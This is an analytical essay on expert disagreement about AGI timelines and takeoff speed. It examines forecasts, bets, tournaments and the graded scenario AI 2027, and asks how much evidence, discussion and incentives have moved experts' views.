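| More computing power, data and engineering | Soon, or else much later | Fast if AI can improve without ever larger experiments |
| A compact method nobody has found | Very hard to predict | Extremely fast, because the hardware already exists |
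| A large collection of skills and knowledge | Late, with no clear moment of arrival | Gradual |
| One or two new parts, such as a world model | Some years after someone finds them | Fast if existing systems can use the new parts at once |

The compact-method account explains how Byrnes can expect language models to disappoint and still expect an explosion.

A discussion in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* similarly distinguishes "sleepwalking" from "lucid" AI researchers. Sleepwalking systems would be superhuman at today's style of research, which is largely trial and error, but extra intelligence would soon stop helping them much, so the feedback loop would face steeply diminishing returns. Lucid systems could switch to a better style of research and might escape those diminishing returns.

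The accounts also differ in what they imply if AGI doesn't arrive. Demski said that if nothing extraordinary had happened by about 2030, when he expected growth in computing power to slow, he would take that as evidence against current methods. Someone who thinks AGI requires an undiscovered idea would have about as much reason to expect it in 2033 as in 2028.

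## Does discussion bring the experts closer together?

Demski and Benson-Tilsen had discussed AGI for years, and their odds still differed by a factor of at least 36. To find out whether that is typical, we need records of experts who wrote down their forecasts, argued about them, and later reported what had changed. The best record is a three-hour conversation in 2023 between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Each gave a median for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. According to Habryka, who brought them together, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

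### What the three argued about

Much of the argument concerned *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up something new from the text it is given, without further training. Cotra thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was far worse at this than people. Human brains evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah but can also run companies, and she thought language models had nothing like that range. She expected AI companies to get round the weakness with larger models and a lot of tinkering. Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 was already so good at programming that a system equivalent to an OpenAI engineer had to be less than ten years away.

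A related question was *transfer*, the ability to apply what is learned in one setting to a very different one. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to improve much at this within a few years. Erdil saw this as one of the main reasons AI wouldn't soon replace most workers. Cotra thought AI could speed up AI research without getting better at transfer, because companies could train models directly on research. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon.

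They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo added about three years to his estimates, while Erdil preferred to multiply his. Kokotajlo said that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of falling solar prices to be safe. His argument is a good defence of forecasts of computing power but a weaker defence of a forecast about remote jobs, because someone still has to imagine the steps from more computing power to an AI that can do those jobs.

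An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power made the disagreement look larger. In 2023, AI companies could still train much bigger models by spending more. Once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, they would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs before this slowdown, within three or four years, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. If AI was not quite able to do them by then, it might take many more years, so a small disagreement about how much computing power it needed could move the median date a lot.

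### A scenario in six stages

Near the end, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which AI advanced very quickly. He asked the others what chance they would give AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen on schedule. The table leaves out the sixth stage, in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026.

| What they would have seen | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
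| Early 2024: a better model that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a model that plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI co-workers for millions, and laboratory researchers about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI that does basically all of one laboratory's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

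By the late-2025 stage, Kokotajlo's odds would have risen by a factor of nine, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about seven. So they largely agreed about how strong the evidence would be and disagreed mainly about their starting odds, as Ana and Ben did when both thought a result was worth a factor of three. Kokotajlo's odds were 16 times Erdil's at the beginning and would have been 21 times Erdil's after four stages of dramatic progress.

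Erdil's jump to 95% depended on how he read the last stage, although it looks like a rare case of agreement about what would settle the matter. He assumed that an AI doing basically all the work could run the whole laboratory. When someone questioned his answer, he said that if the AI could automate the research but not the other work, he might raise his probability only slightly, or not at all. Switching between those readings changed his odds by a factor of up to 44, far more than anything else they discussed, and they finished without settling which reading to use.

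Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and about a year faster than his median forecast. Something like the scenario's late-2025 stage did arrive, but mostly for programmers. In November 2026, about a year behind the scenario, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

### How the forecasts changed

Erdil also described his own median scenario, in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years and individual AI companies would be earning around $30 billion a year in ten. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, less than two years later, and by the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a rate of more than $30 billion a year. Both milestones came about three times as fast as he had expected. His scenario also had AI remaining useful but unable to replace people at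 most jobs into the 2030s, and it is too early to check that.

In early 2025 he commented on the old conversation and shortened his forecast from 40 years to 30. He repeated the new figure later that year in his podcast with Barnett. Revenue had impressed him most, because it is an objective measure and he had expected its growth to slow. But he didn't cut his forecast to a third, because he thought AI had improved at planning and carrying out long tasks only about as fast as he had expected.

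The table compares his medians with Kokotajlo's. The targets differ, as the brackets show, so the gaps are only approximate.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 2027 (99% of remote jobs) | 2063 (the same) | 36 years |
| Early 2025 | 2027 (AGI) | 2055 (all remote jobs) | 28 years |
| November 2026 | 2027 (all AI research) | 2040 ("full automation") | 13 years |

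Erdil's 2040 is much closer to Cotra's original date, 2036, than to his own original date. Kokotajlo's first and latest dates don't show that his median moved later in between. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that *AI 2027* roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median was later by the time they published it. It was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 that November, before he returned to 2027.

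In the podcast (Erdil and Barnett), Barnett asked Erdil why, if he kept moving towards shorter timelines, he didn't move all the way at once. The question was fair because people who update correctly can't predict the direction of their own future shifts. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. That was reasonable at the time, since even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. His move to 2040 makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that Kokotajlo was right.

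### Argument or events?

Erdil said that events had caused his move to 30 years, and Cotra explained her own change similarly. In early 2025 she said that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had helped to fund tests made up of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI to master them in two to three years. Instead, AI looked likely to master them in only a year to a year and a half.

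But she had also expected assistants that could book flights and order shopping, and nothing she tried was good enough to use. She told Kokotajlo that if such assistants had arrived as well, her timelines would have been as short as his. He hadn't expected useful assistants until about 2026, so their absence hardly affected his forecast.

Argument had some influence too. Before the conversation, Davidson's model had led Cotra to allow for AI speeding up AI research before AGI arrives, which removed one of her disagreements with Kokotajlo. During the conversation, Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to expect AI companies to take the fastest route to AGI. By 2025 Cotra was also deferring heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers who understood the arguments as well as she did and used AI far more. Lewis recommends roughly this kind of deference, but Cotra was deferring to people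 with more experience of the evidence, and nobody like that was available to settle her differences with Kokotajlo in 2023.

None of the three reported changing a median during the three hours. Kokotajlo has since run similar exercises several times, and he said participants found them valuable. But they got more from having to write out their own median scenario than from the discussion, so later versions mostly left the discussion out. Greenblatt wasn't sure how many people had changed their minds.

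The clearest test the group found for Erdil's 2023 forecast involved video games. Someone asked him to imagine an AI that had practised on several kinds of game and then became decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the questioner's view. It would also have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's view, though Kokotajlo didn't think his own forecast depended on AI transferring skills in this way.

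GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 came close, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. In November, according to Patel, Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the following year. If that happens, he will have little reason to change his mind again, because he already expected it.

### How much evidence separates them?

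During the 2023 conversation one of the three, apparently Cotra, pointed out that her disagreement with Kokotajlo was small. She gave his scenario a 25% probability and he gave it 50%, a difference she called "literally one bit of evidence". A *bit* is evidence that doubles the odds. She said that one bit is easy to find somewhere, and that it is hard to argue about whether it really is one bit.

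The true figure is a little higher, about 1.6 bits, because moving from 25% to 50% doubles the probability but triples the odds, from 1:3 to 1:1. Her point still stands, because a factor of three can build up from differences too small to discuss. Suppose Ana and Ben consider five independent pieces of evidence. She gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and he gives each 1.2. Nobody could say whose ratio is right for any one piece, but Ana's ratios are each 1.25 times Ben's, and 1.25⁵ is about three. If they both started at 29%, she would now be at about 75% and he at about 50%.

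This makes the gap between medians of four and 13 years much less puzzling, but each of them should still have moved toward the other's view. If Cotra couldn't say where the extra evidence was, she had little reason to think the mistake was Kokotajlo's, and the same applied to him. Giving their views equal weight, by taking the geometric mean of their odds, would have put both at about 37%. Cotra may already have moved some of the way, because she counted Kokotajlo among the few people whose views in 2020 had been clearly more accurate than hers.

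In 2023, Erdil gave a 6% chance of AGI by 2027 and Kokotajlo gave 50%, a difference of four bits. In November 2026, they differed by a factor of at least four, or two bits, about whether a software-only explosion would happen within three years. The smaller gap may not mean that they have moved closer together, because the two forecasts are about different events. Erdil could have become much less sceptical about AGI and still think an explosion unlikely.

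### A tournament and a collaboration

A three-hour conversation between three people is a small test. The Forecasting Research Institute organised a much larger one in the summer of 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists, forecast threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams. They exchanged explanations and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Few changed their minds much over the months of the tournament. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%.

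The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more direct method with a smaller group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together in April and May 2023. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents jointly design a test of their disagreement. These participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term.

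The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) later presented the study in a journal as an exploration of the limits of this method.

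We can compare this gap with the earlier ones by counting the independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, needed to raise the lower forecast to the higher one.

| Who disagreed | About what | Probabilities | Factor in odds | Results needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs in three or four years | 25% and 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Erdil and Kokotajlo, 2026 | A software-only explosion within three years | 20% and 50% | 4 | 3 to 4 |
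| Erdil and Kokotajlo, 2023 | AGI by 2027 | 6% and 50% | 16 | 7 |
| Sceptical and concerned groups, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% | about 200 | 13 |

Cotra's remark about one bit can't explain a 200-fold disagreement. These people differed in large ways they could identify, and two months of organised discussion still didn't bring them together.

Some of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Those odds differ by a factor of only about 1.6. The thousand-year question also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, so it isn't directly comparable with the question about 2100. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) rightly describes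 it as striking that even some sceptics see a real danger in the long run. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly can share many of the concerned group's worries and still give a very low figure for 2100.

The collaboration was a hard test for discussion because the institute chose people because they disagreed, and many had probably heard the main arguments before. Discussion might do more for people who are new to the subject. With only 22 participants, the medians also depend heavily on who took part. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Aaronson's theorem, which implies that people who share a prior and treat each other's numbers as evidence should need far less discussion than these participants had.

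### Where do the arguments part?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements without bringing people together to discuss them. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI's effects in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, including claims the speaker had left unstated. They then paired optimists with pessimists and identified where each pair's arguments conflicted.

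On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. About 40% of the underlying conflicts were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Current facts made up 39% of the claims in the arguments but only 19% of the conflicts. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the conflicts.

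One of the pairs was LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agreed about the current state of AI, and both thought human extinction would be terrible. But they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could limit the damage from bad ones. More facts about today's systems wouldn't settle either question, which helps explain why shared evidence has done so little to bring the experts closer together.

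The percentages warrant caution. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, but this tested only how well the models had extracted the arguments, not how the models had sorted the disagreements. The method also counts a conflict only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. An optimist who cites falling prices and a pessimist who cites a dangerous experiment may be relying on different facts without contradicting each other. The small share of factual conflicts therefore doesn't show that both sides give the same facts equal attention. Like the tournament, this part of the study concerned risk, so it gives only indirect evidence about arrival dates.

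### Agreeing about the next few years

The most successful attempt at agreement came from two groups with very different forecasts. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will change the world over decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the biggest disagreement between the two sides "paradigmatic".

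In Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025), Narayanan said he expected the world of 2027 to look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo replied that he did too, because in his scenario AI advances rapidly inside AI companies during 2027 and transforms the economy only in 2028. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to describe an alternative scenario in the same detail. Narayanan described how one industry, software, might change, but he thought any single scenario for the whole world would be just one sample from a very wide range. This was reasonable, but it left Kokotajlo without a rival forecast to compare with his own.

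A month later, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had written neither work, and looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future but, to their surprise, found none. The workshop eventually led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that the magazine Asterisk published in November 2025.

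The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Several concern policy, such as requiring AI companies to be open about their safety measures, and others are forecasts. Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply) would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade.

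This agreement helps governments, which have to choose policies before anyone knows who is right, but it also makes events less likely to settle the dispute. If both sides expect the same results over the next few years, those results have a likelihood ratio close to one and can't move either side towards the other. AI's rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was one such result, because Kapoor and Narayanan had already said that benchmarks are poor measures of real work and that they expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

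At least one of the 11 agreements seems to have lapsed within a year. Both sides had said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed. Kokotajlo's median was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kokotajlo now expects progress to accelerate after 2027, so he can no longer agree unless he thinks the acceleration will stop well short of strong AGI.

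Narayanan has moved less. In a lecture reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said his framework was correct unless there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. The joint statement had included a similar concession, that he and Kapoor were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement occurred. So both sides accept the same test in principle. But Narayanan also said that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, so he might not count automating one company's research as the discontinuity, while Kokotajlo would consider it the decisive event.

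## What have settled predictions and bets done to the disagreement?

An event can help show whether Kokotajlo or Narayanan is right only if they give it different probabilities. How strongly the outcome favours one view depends on the ratio between the probabilities they gave that outcome. Suppose Ana gives an event a 60% chance of happening and Ben gives it 20%. If it happens, that favours Ana's view by 3 to 1, and an outsider who had thought their views equally likely to be right should now give hers a 75% chance. If it doesn't happen, that favours Ben's view by 80 to 40, or 2 to 1.

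### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about whether takeoff would be gradual, looked for an event of this kind in 2021. In a September conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano kept asking for some sign, visible before the end of the world, that AI would develop differently from earlier technologies. Yudkowsky expected AGI to be different, but he offered few predictions that anyone could check soon. Both men thought an AI able to make itself superintelligent in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap would be longer than two years. Nobody can observe that until takeoff is close.

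Yudkowsky also named several outcomes that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended, and somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

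Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement they could bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

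### A bet worth one bit

The result favours Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, a likelihood ratio of two, or one bit. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would have earned him more credit if AI succeeded, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At 40%, Yudkowsky would have been favoured by a factor of five if AI succeeded, and Christiano by a factor of about 1.5 if it failed.

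Christiano said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, though he would move less if the winning AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. The shift from 30% to 50% implies that he gave a gold medal about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be fast and a 6% chance if it was going to be gradual. The medal was therefore unlikely on either view, but far from ruled out. Moving him from 30% to 95% would take about five independent results of that strength, all favoring a fast takeoff, and the two men had found one after months of looking.

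The medal was also an odd test of the disagreement. Christiano described his forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had worked on computer proofs, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and his case for gradual progress applies mainly to fields where many people compete. Luck mattered too, because a contestant can sometimes win gold with four of the six problems, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for machines. One reader objected that a factor of two gave Yudkowsky far too much credit, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's.

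By the time AI won at the Olympiad, another reader had lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement. Christiano has since become much more worried about speed. *AI #195*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Christiano went on Patel's podcast in November 2026 to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. So much else had happened by then that we can't say how much the Olympiad contributed to his worry.

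### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

A single bet gives very little information, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. We calculated the last column.

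| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters have the best general forecasting records, but they underestimated it by more. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast was close to that of Christiano, who defends gradual takeoff. He gave the actual outcome half the probability that Yudkowsky did, but about 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

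These results should raise our trust in the specialists' picture of AI progress, relative to the superforecasters', by a factor somewhere between about 2.5 and 65. Multiplying the four ratios gives the higher figure, but that treats the results as independent, and all four came out high largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Counting them as a single surprise and comparing the groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, gives the lower figure. If the right factor is six, for example, someone who in 2022 trusted the superforecasters' picture twice as much as the specialists' should now trust the specialists' three times as much.

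The same evidence favours a third view over both the specialists' and the superforecasters'. Someone who had given Olympiad gold a 50% chance would have thought it nearly six times as likely as the specialists did, and more than 20 times as likely as the superforecasters did. So people who only moved from the superforecasters' view to the specialists' probably didn't move far enough.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. The superforecasters seem to have generally expected less change, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. If so, their AI forecasts reflect that habit more than any knowledge of neural networks.

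The superforecasters may have learned from this. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', although LEAP had different members and used a different definition. The experts may not have learned enough, since the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert was probably still underestimating progress.

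### Marking AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario included many numbers so that it could be checked later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated how fast each number had moved compared with the scenario. If something that should have taken six months took nine, its pace was 67%. The overall estimate for 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

That average combines very different results. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025. The best actual model had reached only 74.5%, up from 72% at the start. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than June as predicted.

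In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace, AI would replace the leading company's programmers in mid-2027. Part of the apparent improvement may come from a change of method, because the group dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the failed SWE-bench one. The group also admitted some misses that the percentage leaves out. China had not merged its AI projects or put everything into acquiring computing power, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario predicted.

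Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group concluded that AI was ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for takeoff, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, the speedup was already about as large as the scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. One uncertain estimate of the speedup changed their minds far more than two rounds of grading predictions had.

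The group had reason to grade its own predictions generously, but seems not to have done so. It could have reported a pace of 75% or 84% for 2025 by averaging individual predictions. It chose the lower figure because almost half of those predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less important. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more generous. It put the best model's SWE-bench score in August 2025 at 80%, where the group had used 74.5%, and called a score of 82% in late September "remarkably close" to the target.

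*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027, has had a more mixed outside review. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, two still open, two too early to mark, and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fall behind.

None of these marks gives a likelihood ratio, because that requires a rival forecast. A pace of 75% is strong evidence for the scenario if the sceptics had expected 20%, but little evidence if they had expected 70%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI but that their medians were somewhat later, so they expected the scenario to be a little fast. The scenario's early stages describe steady improvement in programming, which many people who doubt the later explosion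 also expected.

### Predictions by sceptics

Some sceptics have published rival forecasts. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a programmer predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, would not greatly speed up software projects, and would not have taken many jobs outside a few fields. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast. He had thought at the time that there was only about a one-in-five chance of progress as fast as the scenario's. If the sceptic's predictions hold at the end of 2027, the two will have less to disagree about than their reputations suggest.

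The gap is wider between Anthropic and Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt's organisation. Redwood gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, but had to define the prediction more exactly before anyone could test it. If Anthropic meant a probability of at least 50%, the arrival of powerful AI by then would favour its view over Redwood's by a factor of eight or more, and a miss would favour Redwood's by a factor of about two.

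Some doubters have bet money. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (2023), the forum user azsantosk described a wager with Michael Vassar, who bet against it. azsantosk asked how winning such bets could be used to change people's minds. The best answer so far is for people to write down beforehand how much the result would change their views, as Christiano did. This doesn't force anyone to follow through, but it stops the loser from deciding afterwards that the event never mattered.

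### Does short-range skill carry over?

Settled predictions would be much more useful if people who forecast next year well also forecast the next 25 years well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggested using near-term milestones to find out which individual experts were reliable, and there are now enough results to try it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who forecast AI's capabilities and revenue for the end of 2025. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. But they greatly underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion a year when the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI thinks that explains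 only part of the error.

Forecasters who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups scored about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This is weaker evidence about 2050 than it seems, because 90% of the forecasters expected such machines by 2040 and hardly any held the typical LEAP expert's view.

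There is also a good reason why accuracy about benchmarks might not separate people with different timelines. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil differed less about how fast scores would rise than about what high scores would mean, and next year's scores can't settle that. Revenue is better evidence because it measures whether people find AI useful, and even this unusually bullish group underestimated it.

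The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether tournament participants who did well on the 38 settled questions had different views about the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. So we can't just adopt the most accurate forecasters' view of the long run, because they disagree about it as much as everyone else does. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, since most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and nobody yet knows whose long-range forecasts are right.

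Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a few gifted forecasters. It also gives little support to either side on AI, because they disagree about whether the present trend will continue, and extending it presupposes that it will.

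Skill at forecasting AI in particular may be easier to find. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin in the first year. They still underestimated it in the second, but machine-learning researchers had improved by then. This is a reason to give the researchers more weight on questions about the next year or two of AI, but only modestly more on dates decades away.

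The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favor the specialists by a factor of nine, because they gave it nine times the probability, whereas if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% to 91%).

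## How much do incentives, selection and imitation keep experts apart?

Few experts have changed their views much after seeing how predictions turned out. Sceptics say that people at AI companies expect AGI soon because they profit from it, and people at the companies say that sceptics are protecting their reputations. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) proposed that people in general overrate their own reasoning, which could explain the stubbornness on both sides.

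### The case against honest disagreement

Cowen and Hanson ask why people keep disagreeing despite Aumann's theorem, and are left with different priors as the explanation. Lying doesn't seem to explain it, since most people feel sure that they believe what they say. Ignorance of the theorem doesn't seem to explain it either, since academics who have learned it still disagree, even with each other.

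People have opinions on far more topics than their DNA could encode, so they can't be born with a separate prior for each. But they could be born with a general belief that they reason better than others, and that one bias could produce disagreements on many topics. Suppose Ana and Ben form different first impressions of a topic, partly by chance, such as their mood or how somebody first described it to them. If each thinks they reason better than the other, neither will use the other's opinion to correct their first impression, so they will keep disagreeing.

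Two surveys that Cowen and Hanson cite provide some evidence of the bias. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In the other, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

Cowen and Hanson ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, without trying to settle whether such priors are irrational. Colleagues complain when a manager assigns himself an important presentation that a subordinate is better qualified to give, yet they favour themselves in much the same way. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, although they think people mostly deceive themselves.

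Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare the exceptions must be. If one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics were free of this fault, and each academic had 1,000 long conversations with random colleagues, about ten pairs of exceptions should have recognised each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, apart from possible cases of cult-like devotion, so they thought nobody had much reason to consider themselves an exception.

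One weakness of the argument is that Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from their complaints. Someone can condemn the manager and still think two careful economists may start from different priors. Cowen and Hanson also allow for honest disagreement when people are born with different attitudes that don't flatter them. That exception could matter a lot for AI, because a tendency to trust trends or expect bottlenecks isn't self-flattering.

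Their theory is also better at explaining why Ana and Ben don't move towards each other than at explaining where they started. People in laboratories tend to have different opinions about AGI from people in universities. If chance impressions were the main cause, opinions would be scattered more or less at random, so we also need causes that affect whole groups.

### Money and careers

Heads of AI companies have to attract investors, and predicting AGI soon probably helps. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from staff at AI laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise it. If money explained most of the disagreement, people with the same employer should largely agree, and people who changed employers should change their forecasts.

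The evidence doesn't fit either prediction well. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo still expected AGI soon after he left OpenAI, so his forecast evidently didn't depend on working for an AI company. But one case is weak evidence, and he now has a reputation for short timelines to protect.

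Public statements are also hard to interpret. In 2023 Dario Amodei said that within two or three years, an AI might seem like a well-educated human in an hour's conversation. In early 2025 he predicted systems that outperform nearly everyone by 2026 or 2027. Critics complained that his date stayed about two years away, and compared him to Elon Musk, who spent a decade promising self-driving cars within about a year. But the first target is much easier than the second, so Amodei's two statements don't clearly conflict.

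At about the same time, OpenAI was reportedly forecasting revenue of $100–120 billion for 2029, which seemed low for a company that expected AGI soon. One defender of short timelines suggested that investors wouldn't have believed a higher figure. That may be true, but a company's motives don't help us choose between high and low forecasts if they can explain both.

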